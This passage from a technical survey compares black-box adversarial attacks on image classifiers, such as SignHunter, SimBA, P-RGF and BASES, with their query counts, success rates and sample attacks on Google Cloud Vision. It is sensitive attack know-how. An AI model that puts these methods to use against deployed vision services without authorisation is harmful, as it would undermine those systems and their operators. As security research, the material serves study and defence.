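The Square Attack tries only corners because one of them would be optimal if the loss were linear. The same reasoning applies here, so the attacker only has to find a pattern of signs. To check this against real attacks, Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples. Most values of the perturbation ended at one limit or the other, and results on ImageNet were similar. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient,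 Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, also found most of their successful examples at the edges of the ball.

Neither observation proves that the best adversarial examples are at corners. In the ℓ∞ norm, PGD moves each value by a whole step and clips it, so any value whose gradient sign stays the same ends up at its limit. Lapid and colleagues use the stripes and squares of the Square Attack, which also tend to put values at their limits. But PGD is a strong white-box attack, so if it usually ends near a corner, an attacker probably loses little by searching only there.

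For Inception v3, the ball has 2^268,203 corners. A real attacker sees only the loss, but *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) considers an idealised attacker who learns from each query how many of her n signs are wrong. Even this attacker needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries to be sure of finding every sign, or about 14,900 for Inception v3.

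The attacker doesn't need every sign to be correct. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated Ilyas and colleagues' test of partly random signs on three networks, one each for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Correct signs for the 30% of gradient components with the largest magnitudes were enough to fool each network on about 70% of images.

### SignHunter: flipping ever smaller blocks

In SignHunter, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack, the attacker gives every input value a sign and moves it by ε in that direction. She then tries to raise the classification loss J:

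1. Reverse all the signs and query the result. Keep the reversal if J is at least as high as the best so far.
2. Do the same for the first half of the values, then for the second half.
3. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single values.

The order and boundaries of the blocks are fixed in advance, and the attacker learns one sign flip per block. She can't return to a block of the same size during the pass, but she can undo all or part of an accepted flip by flipping smaller blocks inside it.

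A full pass takes about two queries per input value, or 536,000 for Inception v3. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that after a full pass the attack is at least as effective as FGSM, a white-box attack that takes a single step of size ε along the gradient's signs. The proof requires the loss to be close to linear over a step of that size. The guarantee doesn't cover the usual ImageNet experiment, because 10,000 queries are only enough to finish the blocks of about 65 values and part of the next smaller size.

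How much she gains before then depends on the structure of the gradient. Take the simplified case used earlier for NES, with gradient components of equal size and a score of right signs minus wrong ones. Suppose she starts with random signs. Within a block of b values, the right and wrong signs nearly cancel, and choosing the better of the two orientations scores about 0.8√b on average. With m blocks covering all n values, the total is

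m · 0.8√(n/m) = 0.8√(nm)

For 4,096 blocks, this is about 26,500, or a tenth of a perfect step. The attacker needs about 8,200 queries to reach that stage, and NES with antithetic pairs needs as many to reach the same score if the gradient doesn't change. In this linear case, the earlier, larger blocks don't affect the final score, because each small block ends with its better orientation regardless of what happened before.

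The halving helps when neighbouring values need the same sign. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say that SignHunter uses no data-dependent prior, but their pseudocode gives a vector of all ones as an example starting point. Its blocks are runs of consecutive values, which in an image array are usually neighbouring pixels. Starting from all ones therefore shifts all the values in a block equally, much as tiling does.

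An early query can also succeed by itself, because every query submits an image changed at full strength. Against an undefended classifier of handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, SignHunter succeeded on every image after an average of 12 queries. At that point, the attacker is still flipping the sign of the change in an eighth of the image at a time, or three and a half rows of pixels. Crude patterns work better with such a large ε than they would in the usual ImageNet test.

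If queries remain after a full pass, the attacker starts again from the altered image. Subtracting ε from a value at its upper limit then only returns it to its original level, so the search leaves the corners. On a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw the loss dip after each full pass and suspected this was why. They suggest steps of 2ε, as the Square Attack uses.

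### Gradient estimation or local search?

Zheng and colleagues list SignHunter under gradient estimation, although it works by accepting and rejecting flips. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe it in the same way. They call the task gradient sign estimation and score a sign vector q by the finite difference

[J(x + εq) − J(x)] / ε

But every candidate in a pass has the same J(x) and ε, so subtracting J(x) and dividing by ε doesn't change which candidate scores higher. The attacker would accept the same flips if she compared the raw losses. As a procedure, SignHunter is a local search over corners. Andriushchenko and colleagues group it with other discrete searches and treat gradient signs as its motivation.

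The two descriptions agree when the loss is linear, because the best corner is then the one given by the gradient's signs. When the loss is nonlinear, the best corner may have different signs, and SignHunter chooses signs that give a higher loss even if they differ from the gradient's. In ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, SignHunter failed on 21% of images, while FGSM failed on 32% despite having the exact gradient. The comparison slightly favours SignHunter because it could use any queries left after its first pass to start again from a better image.

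The classification matters in practice because it suggests that the methods have different weaknesses. Rounding can erase the small probes that NES and Bandits use, but not a SignHunter flip, which changes each value by as much as a square does in the Square Attack.

### The Parsimonious attack: choosing a set of blocks

Moon and colleagues describe a corner by the set S of blocks that the attacker raises by ε. She lowers the rest by ε. She looks for the set with the highest loss, F(S). She starts with S empty, then alternates between adding and removing blocks, making only changes that increase the loss.

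In the ImageNet attack, the first grid has 8 by 8 blocks for each of the three colours, or 192 in all. After adding and removing blocks at each size, the attacker splits every block into four and continues from the same pattern, so the next grids have 768, 3,072 and 12,288 blocks. A budget of 10,000 queries is too small to test every block in the last grid, but Moon and colleagues report that most attacks end at an early stage. The grids are fixed, and the attacker learns which blocks to raise. She can reverse a choice in a removal step or refine it on a finer grid.

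The attacker would soon run out of queries if she measured every block again after each addition. She avoids this by assuming that F is submodular, meaning that adding a block helps less when S already contains more blocks. An old measurement is then an upper limit on what the block can contribute now. Suppose that, before the latest addition, two of the remaining blocks had measured gains of 0.20 and 0.05. She measures the block with the larger gain again and gets 0.15. Since this exceeds 0.05, she can add that block without measuring the other again.

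Moon and colleagues show that F isn't always submodular. Their counterexample has two pixels, both initially 0, which the attacker can set to −1 or +1. The loss is log(1 + exp(x₁ + x₂)). With both pixels at −1, raising one to +1 adds 0.57 to the loss. Raising the second then adds 1.43, but if F were submodular, the second gain would be no larger than the first.

The classifier is linear, so the failure here comes from the curved loss. If the attacker used the logit margin, each pixel would contribute the same amount in either order, and the condition would hold exactly. Moon and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which has this curvature, and real networks add more.

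For a submodular F that is never negative, a known theorem says that this kind of local search reaches at least a third of the best possible loss, provided the attacker checks both S and the pattern with every sign reversed. Moon and colleagues extend it to functions that are only approximately submodular. If C is the best set, their guarantee becomes

⅓ · [F(C) + ξλ]

where λ is zero or negative and measures the worst violation by any pair of blocks, and ξ depends on how much S and C overlap. Suppose that, on the first grid of 192 blocks, a quarter belong to both sets, a quarter to neither, and a quarter to each set alone. Then ξ is 9,168. If the highest possible loss is 10, a violation of just 0.0011 by one pair reduces the guarantee to zero. The violation in the two-pixel example is 0.87.

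The theorem also assumes that the attacker continues until no single change helps, but to save queries the attack makes only one round of additions and removals on each grid, in batches of 64 blocks. Better evidence comes from an experiment on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where adding blocks alone reached losses similar to those of white-box PGD, and alternating additions with removals did slightly better. The underlying assumption therefore seems to hold well enough for the search to work, even though the bound gives no useful guarantee.

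Moon and colleagues also tried starting with blocks 64 and 128 pixels wide instead of 32. The Parsimonious attack's success rate stayed high and varied little, while that of Bandits varied more when they changed its settings. The comparison was uneven, since they varied two of the Bandits settings by a factor of 100 and the block size by a factor of only 4. Even so, the Parsimonious attack has only one setting to tune, the block size.

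### Why sign search suits the ℓ2 norm badly

An ℓ2 ball has no corners, and the best ℓ2 step is proportional to the gradient, so finding it requires the relative sizes of the gradient's components as well as their signs. SignHunter still changes every input value by the same amount, which can be at most ε/√n for an input with n values. With ε = 5 on Inception v3, that limit is 0.0097, about a fifth of the 0.05 allowed in the usual ℓ∞ test.

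Even with every sign correct, the attacker obtains only part of the best possible gain. Under a linear loss, the fraction is

‖g‖₁ / (√n·‖g‖₂)

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. If the components follow a bell curve, the fraction is about 0.80, which is a modest loss. If only a tenth of the values affect the prediction, and all of those matter equally, it falls to 0.32. The attacker is then spending most of her ℓ2 allowance on pixels that do nothing.

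Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly make the same point with 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and an ℓ2 limit of ε = 3. SignHunter has to change all 784 pixels by about 0.1 each, while another attack could change nine pixels by 1, the full distance between black and white. In their experiments on three datasets and two norms, SignHunter used fewer queries than the other attacks at almost every success rate, except in the ℓ2 test on ImageNet, where Bandits was more efficient above a success rate of about 35%.

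### SimBA: steps the attacker can't take back

SimBA, introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), is designed for the ℓ2 norm. It starts with an orthonormal basis, a list of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. The attacker randomly picks a direction q that she hasn't tried yet and adds 0.2q to the image. If the true class's probability falls, she keeps the change. Otherwise she tries subtracting 0.2q instead, and if that doesn't help either, she leaves the image as it was. Each direction takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

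In the simplest basis, each direction is a single colour value of one pixel. Guo and colleagues also tested a basis of cosine waves across the image, starting with the lowest frequencies, which vary slowly from pixel to pixel. On a ResNet-50, at least one of the two signs lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency waves, compared with 73% of the single pixels. The waves also lowered it more on average.

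Searching over low-frequency waves instead of pixels made the attack faster on ImageNet but limited the changes it could find. In untargeted attacks, the median was 582 queries with waves and 944 with pixels. In targeted attacks it was 4,854 and 7,038, but the wave version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. Some images apparently need fine detail that low-frequency waves can't supply, and Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the frequencies separately for each image. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, the waves gave no advantage.

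Waves also have the practical disadvantage of spreading each step's ℓ2 length of 0.2 over an entire colour channel. On an image 224 pixels wide, this changes every pixel by less than half a brightness level, so rounding would erase the first step when the image is saved. A single-pixel step of the same length changes one colour value by 51 levels.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared lengths of the steps add up. After T accepted steps, the change to the image has length 0.2√T, if no values need clipping. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 5 can take 625 steps. If she halves the step size, she can take four times as many. When the loss is linear, this doubles the expected fall in the loss but takes four times as many queries.

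Perpendicular directions also make every accepted step permanent. If the attacker adds 0.2q, no later step has any component along q, so that part of the change stays at 0.2 until the attack ends. If later steps change the image so that adding q now raises the true class's probability, she can't reverse the step, and it still uses 0.04 of her squared allowance of 25. Andriushchenko and colleagues criticise SimBA for this and for making only small changes at each step.

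Guo and colleagues chose this design so that no query would be used to cancel an earlier step. How much this weakens the attack depends on how often a good direction later turns bad. They found that, on average, the true class's probability falls almost linearly along a randomly chosen direction, which suggests that early choices often remain good. But they measured one direction at a time and didn't test whether an accepted step still helps after hundreds of others. Removing old steps late in an attack would test this.

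SimBA moves the same distance along every accepted direction, whether the step lowers the probability a lot or barely at all. SignHunter has the same weakness in the ℓ2 norm, but it does less harm in SimBA because directions the attacker hasn't tried use none of her allowance.

The method is easy to adapt to services that return several labels. Guo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision by minimising the highest score among an image's original top three labels. Within 5,000 calls per image, they removed all three labels from about 70% of 50 images. At the price they quote, $1.50 per 1,000 calls, an attempt that used all 5,000 calls would have cost $7.50.

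### Evolutionary search

Evolution strategies adjust a distribution of candidate images according to which ones score well. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, applied several of them to tiled changes on a fixed grid. In the simplest, (1+1)-ES, the attacker doubles the size of her random changes after a success and shrinks it by about 16% after a failure, so the size stays roughly constant if one change in five succeeds. CMA-ES also learns which tiles should change together. A diagonal version needs less computation because it learns only a separate step size for each tile. In all of these, the attacker can move back towards an earlier pattern at any time.

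Meunier and colleagues compared a search inside the ball with a search over its corners, using diagonal CMA-ES and 50 tiles per side in both. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the corner search needed a median of 38 queries, against 191 for the search inside the ball, but succeeded slightly less often (97.4% against 98.7%). In targeted attacks, the corner search succeeded on 64.2% of images and the search inside the ball on 94.0%.

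They attribute the lower untargeted success rate to the restriction to corners. This restriction is unlikely to explain the targeted result, because the Parsimonious attack also searches only corners and succeeded on every image in the same test. Unlike the Parsimonious attack, the corner version of the evolutionary attack learns a probability for each sign and draws a new random pattern for every query, so the same settings can produce different losses. This noise may matter more when the attacker needs one particular class.

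The low medians also have a simpler cause. Meunier and colleagues found that a single random pattern of tiles, each shifted by ±0.05, often fools a convolutional network without any search. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks they tested.

Lapid and colleagues keep a population of altered images. They combine pairs by exchanging a run of pixels and then change random squares, as in the Square Attack. A pattern lost from one image may remain in another, so the attacker has more ways to recover from a bad choice. However, she has to query every image in each generation.

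### Bayesian optimization

The searches above keep little information about rejected changes. In Bayesian optimization, the attacker uses every result to build a statistical model of the loss, usually a Gaussian process. For any untried change, the model predicts the loss and gives a measure of uncertainty. An acquisition function combines the two to choose the next query, favouring changes with a promising predicted loss or high uncertainty. A poor early choice doesn't limit later ones, because each query can test any point in the search space.

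The difficulty is the number of unknowns. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which uses the method with labels alone, calls a direct search over Inception v3's 268,203 input values practically infeasible. Meunier and colleagues ruled out the versions available in their software because the initial sampling takes queries in proportion to the number of unknowns. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for a small pattern and enlarges it to cover the image, as in ZOO. It reports up to 80% fewer queries than earlier attacks when the query budget is low.

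According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the advantage disappears with larger query budgets. Computing time is one likely reason, since fitting a standard Gaussian process to ten times as many queries takes about a thousand times as long. The small pattern also limits what the attacker can find, as tiles do in Bandits.

A Gaussian process starts with a guess about the loss. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) uses a surrogate model's loss as this guess and adjusts its weight as the target's scores come in. The attacker therefore doesn't have to learn the target's loss from scratch.

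## Using other models as a source of prior information

A surrogate model can give the attacker a gradient as well as a first guess at the loss. She can compute this gradient at any image without querying the target, and it often points partly in the same direction as the target's gradient. In a hybrid attack, she uses the target's scores to correct the surrogate's gradient.

### Weighting a surrogate by its accuracy

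*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the prior-guided random gradient-free (P-RGF) method. The attacker measures the slope of the loss along k random directions, much as in NES, but biases those directions towards the surrogate's gradient. A later related method, History-PRGF, reuses the attacker's own last gradient estimate.

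Let g be the target's gradient, v the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and α the cosine similarity between them. If α is negative, the attacker reverses v. Each probe direction is

uᵢ = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·rᵢ

where rᵢ is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to v. Here λ is the share of the probe's squared length that lies along v. The attacker measures the slope sᵢ along each uᵢ with a forward difference, and her estimate ĝ is the average of the k vectors sᵢuᵢ.

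The best λ makes ĝ recover as much of the gradient as possible. If g has length 1, the share of its squared length that a well-scaled ĝ recovers is

R = ⟨E[ĝ], g⟩² / E‖ĝ‖²

which is roughly the squared cosine similarity between ĝ and g. Two averages determine it:

1. On average, ĝ keeps a fraction λ of the gradient's component along v and a fraction (1 − λ)/(d − 1) of everything else. Its average inner product with g is therefore M = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(d − 1).
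2. Each term sᵢuᵢ also has an average squared length of M, because uᵢ has length 1. Averaging k such terms gives E‖ĝ‖² = M/k + (1 − 1/k)·m, where m = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(d − 1)² is the squared length of the average estimate.

With λ = 1, every probe repeats v and R equals α². With λ = 0, the attacker ignores the surrogate and R is (1 − α²)k/(d + k − 2), which is close to k/d when α is small. Maximising R gives three cases:

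- If α² ≤ 1/(d + 2k − 2), the best λ is 0.
- If α² ≥ (2k − 1)/(d + 2k − 2), the best λ is 1, and the attacker uses v itself as her estimate.
- In between, the best λ is (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2k − 2) − 1) / (2α²dk − α⁴d(d + 2k − 2) − 1).

When the surrogate is useless (α = 0), the attacker probes at random and gets the usual cosine similarity of about √(k/d). With a perfect surrogate (α = 1), v is already the right direction, so no further probes are needed. For any surrogate better than a random vector, the best λ rises with α and falls as k grows, because more queries improve the attacker's own measurements.

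### A surrogate with a cosine similarity of 0.1

Suppose the target is Inception v3 and the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's. The angle between them is 84 degrees, but the surrogate's gradient is still closer to the target's than an estimate from 100 queries without a surrogate, where 50 antithetic pairs give a cosine similarity of only 0.014. With k = 50, the cut-off for relying on the surrogate alone is √(99/268,301), or about 0.019. The surrogate's cosine similarity is well above this, so the attacker uses v as it stands.

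Probing as well would barely help. If she measured the slope along v and 49 random directions perpendicular to it, and combined them in the best way, the cosine similarity would rise from 0.1 to 0.101.

The attacker still has to estimate α, which is the slope along v divided by the length of g. One query at x and one along v give the slope. Cheng and colleagues estimate the length from the slopes along ten random directions. The square of such a slope averages ‖g‖²/d, so d times the mean of the ten squares estimates ‖g‖². The resulting length is typically off by about a fifth, which doesn't matter here because α estimates of 0.08 and 0.12 are both far above the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues repeat the ten probes only every tenth step, so ten steps take about 30 queries. Random probing with 50 forward differences per step would take 510 queries, and the direction of each step would be only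 a seventh as accurate.

The same check protects the attacker from a bad surrogate. If α is zero, she has used about 20 extra queries per ten steps, or 4%.

P-RGF is less efficient between the two cut-offs because its probes all contain some of v and so partly repeat the same measurement. If the surrogate is exactly as good as 50 random probes, with a cosine similarity of 0.014, the best λ is about 0.02 and the combined estimate reaches only 0.016. Measuring v once and keeping the other probes perpendicular to it, as History-PRGF does, would give 0.019.

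### What the surrogate added in practice

Cheng and colleagues attacked three undefended ImageNet classifiers, using ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. They allowed 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 radius of √(0.001·d). For Inception v3 this radius is 16.4, more than three times the radius of 5 in the Square Attack's tests. The table gives average queries per successful attack. RGF is the same estimator without a surrogate, and the tiled versions draw their random directions from Bandits' 7,500 tiles.

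| Target | RGF | P-RGF | Tiled RGF | Tiled P-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

The surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43% to 61% without tiling and by 29% to 46% with it. The reduction is smaller with tiling because tiling makes the attacker's own probes more accurate, which leaves less for the surrogate to add. The success rate was already at least 97.7% without the surrogate and hardly changed with it. Against a defence that randomly alters each image before classifying it, however, the surrogate raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4%. The random changes hide the small differences that the attacker measures, but the surrogate's gradient doesn't depend on those measurements.

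Estimating α was worth the extra queries. With λ fixed at 0.5, the attack on Inception v3 needed 1,119 queries and succeeded slightly less often than with no surrogate (96.5% against 97.7%). Cheng and colleagues also found that the surrogate's gradient became less similar to the target's as an attack went on, so a weight that suits the first steps is too high for later ones.

### Searching only among surrogate gradients

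*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) goes further by replacing the random noise in the Bandits loop with surrogate gradients. At each step, the attacker picks one of several surrogates and computes its gradient at the current image. She then uses two queries to measure how the target's loss changes along that gradient, and updates her latent vector accordingly.

With five surrogates, the attacker chooses among five directions for each image instead of thousands. But if the target's gradient has little in common with any of them, more queries won't help. Yan and colleagues found that adding random directions helped little, but that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units inside the surrogate, worked. Each resulting copy has a somewhat different gradient, so a few networks provide many directions. The dropout rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per step to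 50%, so the attacker explores more the longer an attack takes.

In ℓ∞ attacks on Inception v3 with a radius of 0.05, the Subspace attack failed on 1.1% of images and averaged 462 queries, compared with 4.2% and 887 for Bandits. The gain was smaller in targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the Subspace attack averaged 4,360 queries and Bandits 5,003.

### Searching over the weights of an ensemble

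In BASES, the attacker never estimates the target's gradient. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, give each of 20 surrogates a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For any set of weights, the attacker runs PGD on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, which produces one altered image. She then searches over the weights:

1. Start with equal weights, craft an image and query the target.
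2. If that fails, choose one surrogate and craft two more images, one with its weight raised and one with it lowered.
3. Query both, keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the target, and move on to another surrogate.

The search has 20 unknowns, and every query submits an image that probably already fools most of the surrogates. In targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images against VGG-19 and on more than 99% against DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, using an average of 1.8 to 3 queries. The next-best attacks in the comparison needed 70 to 101 queries and succeeded less often.

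Much of this success comes from transfer alone. The first query uses no feedback from the target, and it succeeded in 54% of the targeted attacks on VGG-19. Feedback raised that rate to 96% within 50 queries. Untargeted attacks averaged 1.2 queries, so feedback hardly mattered for them.

### Learned distributions of changes

An attacker can also use surrogates to learn which kinds of change tend to work. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CG-Attack, which trains a generative network to turn Gaussian noise into a change to a given image. Training tries many random changes on the surrogates and fits the network to produce those with lower adversarial loss more often. This avoids having to craft a large set of adversarial examples first.

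The attacker transfers only the network's mapping from noise to image changes. For each image, she uses the target's scores to adjust the mean and spread of the Gaussian noise. Feng and colleagues use "surrogate biases" to mean differences between the surrogate and the target in architecture, training images and class labels. They argue that the mapping should still work when the labels differ, because it depends on the image and not on a class, and that adjusting the noise can compensate for differences in architecture and training images.

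MCG, the strongest score-based attack in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, also trains a generator on a surrogate model, but trains it to adapt quickly. The attacker treats each image as a new task and fine-tunes the generator on scores from the current image and a few earlier attacks. This carries information from one image to the next, whereas Bandits carries it only from one step to the next.

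### A stand-in that answers queries

The Simulator attack by Ma and colleagues uses a surrogate to replace some queries to the target, instead of using it to supply search directions. They train one network, the Simulator, on data from attacks on many other networks, so it can learn to imitate an unfamiliar classifier from a few examples. The attacker then runs Bandits, querying the target for the first ten steps and fine-tuning the Simulator on the answers. After that, she queries the target only at every fifth step and uses the Simulator's scores for the other four.

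A run of 1,000 steps would normally take 2,000 queries. With the Simulator it takes 416, if the simulated scores are accurate enough that the attack needs no extra steps. That count excludes the work of preparing the Simulator. For CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues collected training data from 14 networks, one of them 1,202 layers deep, and trained each network for 164 to 300 passes through the dataset. Cai and colleagues consider such simulators resource-intensive to train and hard to scale to large datasets.

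### Searching inside a diffusion model

A prior can also come from a model of images that was not trained for classification. AdvFlow, an earlier attack, runs NES on the internal representation of such a model and projects the result back into the ε-ball. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* does something similar with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which generates pictures by removing noise in steps.

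The attacker encodes the photograph and works backwards through the last five of 20 noise-removal steps. The model then repeats those five steps to remove the noise again. Before the first step and after each one, she runs an ordinary score-based attack on the latent representation, shifting each number by at most 0.1. The remaining steps turn her shifts into natural-looking image content. She makes at most 120 queries at each of these six points, or 720 per image.

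The paper tested six attacks in this way on 11 classifiers, which averaged 89.4% accuracy on the original images. ZO-signSGD reduced this to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack that relied on transfer alone. The transfer attack made no queries to the target, so the result suggests that making 720 queries works somewhat better than making none. ZO-signSGD's images also looked more natural by a standard statistical measure. Steering the noise removal towards the target's second-ranked class cut accuracy further, to 6.1%, but made the images less natural.

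The attacks rank differently than in pixel space. NES, ZO-signSGD and SignHunter, which change every latent number in each query, reduced accuracy to between 12% and 14%. The Square Attack reduced it to 24.1% and SimBA to 70.8%. One likely reason is that each latent number affects a whole patch of pixels, so squares no longer have that advantage over dense noise. SimBA changes one number at a time and has too few queries to change many.

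These results aren't directly comparable with the others because the method doesn't limit the final change to the pixels, so an image may end up far outside the usual ε-ball. The method also requires a large image generator instead of a surrogate classifier.

### What a query count leaves out

A count of queries to the target leaves out the labelled images used to train each surrogate, the training itself, and the computation during the attack. With 20 surrogates, BASES took 18 seconds to craft one query on a consumer graphics card, so an attack that used all 50 queries took 15 minutes. An attacker limited to ten queries a second could make 9,000 ordinary queries in that time.

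If an attacker has unlabelled photographs and labels each one by querying the target, the training data can be roughly measured in queries. Yan and colleagues trained their ImageNet surrogates on about 75,000 images, which would take about 75,000 queries to label. On Inception v3, their attack used 425 fewer queries per success than Bandits, so it would take about 180 successful attacks to offset the labelling. This would not save queries for someone who wants to alter one photograph, but in an evaluation on 1,000 images the labels add only 75 queries per image.

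Attackers generally don't need to train surrogate models for ImageNet, because public ones are free. When Cai and colleagues wrote, the Torchvision library alone offered 56 trained ImageNet classifiers, and they downloaded their 20 surrogates from it. They concede that a diverse ensemble may be hard to find for other tasks. For example, there are no public models similar to a classifier for defects in a factory's own products.

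A test of BASES on Google Cloud Vision offers some evidence that public models help in attacking a private one. BASES changed the top label on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries, although Google's labels differ from ImageNet's and its models are unknown. But the criterion was lenient, because a change from "tulip" to "flower" would count as a success.

Whether surrogates make a comparison unfair depends on its purpose. An evaluator who wants to know how vulnerable an ImageNet classifier is should allow them, since a real attacker would use them. If she wants to know which search procedure makes the best use of scores, she should compare attacks that have the same information. P-RGF with a fixed λ and P-RGF with an estimated λ can be compared this way because both use the same surrogate. A comparison of BASES with Bandits mostly measures the value of the 20 extra networks that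 BASES uses.

### Surrogates that match the target badly

How much a surrogate helps also depends on how closely it resembles the target. In the P-RGF experiments, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate saved the largest share of queries when the target was ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family, and the smallest share when the target was Inception v3.

Yan and colleagues varied the training data instead. Their target was a CIFAR-10 classifier, and they trained the same five surrogate architectures on three sets of images.

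| Surrogates' training images | Average queries, no dropout | Failure rate, no dropout | Average queries, dropout up to 50% | Failure rate, dropout up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own 50,000 | 59 | 1.4% | 111 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 others | 239 | 3.2% | 212 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 others | 519 | 9.6% | 392 | 0.3% |

Bandits averaged 713 queries on this target and failed on 1.2% of images. Surrogates trained on the target's own data reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 12, but an attacker rarely has that data. An attacker who trained surrogates on 2,000 other images without dropout would fail eight times as often as with Bandits. Dropout removes nearly all of those failures, and the attack still needs fewer queries than Bandits. Even the worst surrogates had learned the same ten classes as the target, so the table doesn't show how a mismatch in labels would affect the attack.

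In published tests, the target is often more similar to the models that supply prior information than it appears. The BASES ensemble included relatives of all three main targets: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. In the Simulator's tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, one target was DenseNet-121, and three other DenseNets supplied training data, although Ma and colleagues describe their targets as completely different in architecture from the networks that supplied it.

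Cai and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels. They recorded the images that BASES produced while attacking VGG-19 and replayed them against six other networks. Nearly all the targeted attacks succeeded on five of the six. On ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, 18% succeeded at the first query and 63% by the end. The ensemble contained one transformer, the smaller ViT-B-16, but BASES had set the ensemble's weights while attacking VGG-19, a convolutional network. An attacker with access to ViT-L-16's scores could have shifted weight towards ViT-B-16.

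## How each family divides queries between exploring and exploiting

The attacks described so far differ in what the attacker remembers between queries, what she tries next and when she keeps a change. The table compares the main ones.

| Attack | What she remembers | What she tries next | When she keeps a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | The current image | Random noise, added and subtracted | After every estimate |
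| Bandits | The current image and a direction | The remembered direction, plus and minus random noise | After every pair of queries |
| P-RGF | The current image | Random directions tilted towards a surrogate's gradient | After every estimate |
| Square Attack | The best image, its margin and the step number | A one-colour square at a random position | If the margin falls |
| SignHunter | The best sign pattern and her place in a fixed list | The next block in the list, with its signs reversed | If the loss is at least as high as before |
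| Parsimonious | The raised blocks and old measurements of the others | The block with the largest recorded gain | If the loss rises |
| SimBA | The current image and the untried directions | An untried direction, then its opposite | If the true class's probability falls, and then permanently |
| Bayesian optimization | Every query and its result | The change with the best mix of predicted loss and uncertainty | Every result updates the model |

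NES discards its gradient estimates, but the current image still partly records them because each pixel's value accumulates the past steps. Bandits stores a direction as well as the image. The Square Attack uses the step number to set the size of the next square.

In NES and Bandits, the attacker moves after every gradient estimate without checking whether the last move helped. Square Attack never moves to a worse image, but the attacker learns very little from a rejected proposal. In the ℓ∞ experiments, NES used 100 queries per step and Bandits used two. Every Square Attack query tests an image that the attacker would be willing to submit, so its queries don't divide into exploring and exploiting.

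### Where exploration has a formal meaning

In bandit optimization, exploring an uncertain point may add more to the player's regret than exploiting the best point known so far. Ilyas and colleagues apply this framework to gradient estimation, where the points are directions and regret compares the player's choices with the best single direction.

Each query counts the same whether the image the attacker tests is good or bad, and she wants to find one misclassified image quickly, not keep her average loss low. The "pure exploration" problem in bandit theory, where only the final choice counts, matches this goal more closely, but Bandits isn't derived from it.

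The setting δ, which Ilyas and colleagues call "bandit exploration", controls only where the attacker measures the loss. It doesn't divide her query budget between old and new directions, and on a linear loss it has no effect on the update in their pseudocode.

Some methods do make that division explicitly, without using regret. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, studied optimization with an imperfect substitute for the gradient. They draw random probes with covariance

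(s/n)·I + ((1 − s)/k)·UUᵀ

where n is the number of inputs and the columns of U are k perpendicular directions that seem promising. The share s of the probe's variance is spread over all inputs, and the rest stays within the promising directions. They choose s to minimise the expected squared error of one estimate. P-RGF chooses its λ in a similar way. Bayesian optimization has an explicit rule too, since its acquisition function gives credit for uncertainty.

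The terms "exploration" and "exploitation" only describe what the Square Attack, SignHunter and SimBA do. In the Square Attack, the large early squares can be called exploration and the small later ones exploitation, but the schedule of square sizes doesn't come from a calculation of how useful each is.

### A 64-pixel example

The differences are easier to measure in a small example with a grey image of 8 by 8 pixels and a margin that is exactly linear in the 64 pixel values. Every component of the gradient is either 1 or -1, and the sign is constant within each 4 by 4 quadrant. The attacker doesn't know the signs. She can move each pixel by up to 0.05 and wants to move it against the sign of its gradient component.

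Eight perpendicular random directions give an estimate with a cosine similarity to the true gradient of √(8/64), or about 0.35. Independent directions overlap slightly and give 0.34. If the attacker moves every pixel according to the signs of the perpendicular estimate, about 41 of the 64 pixels move the right way. Bandits without tiles is no more accurate after eight pairs of queries, but the attacker keeps adding to the same estimate, and its similarity reaches about 0.71 after 64 pairs. NES makes a new estimate from every eight pairs, so its similarity stays at 0.34.

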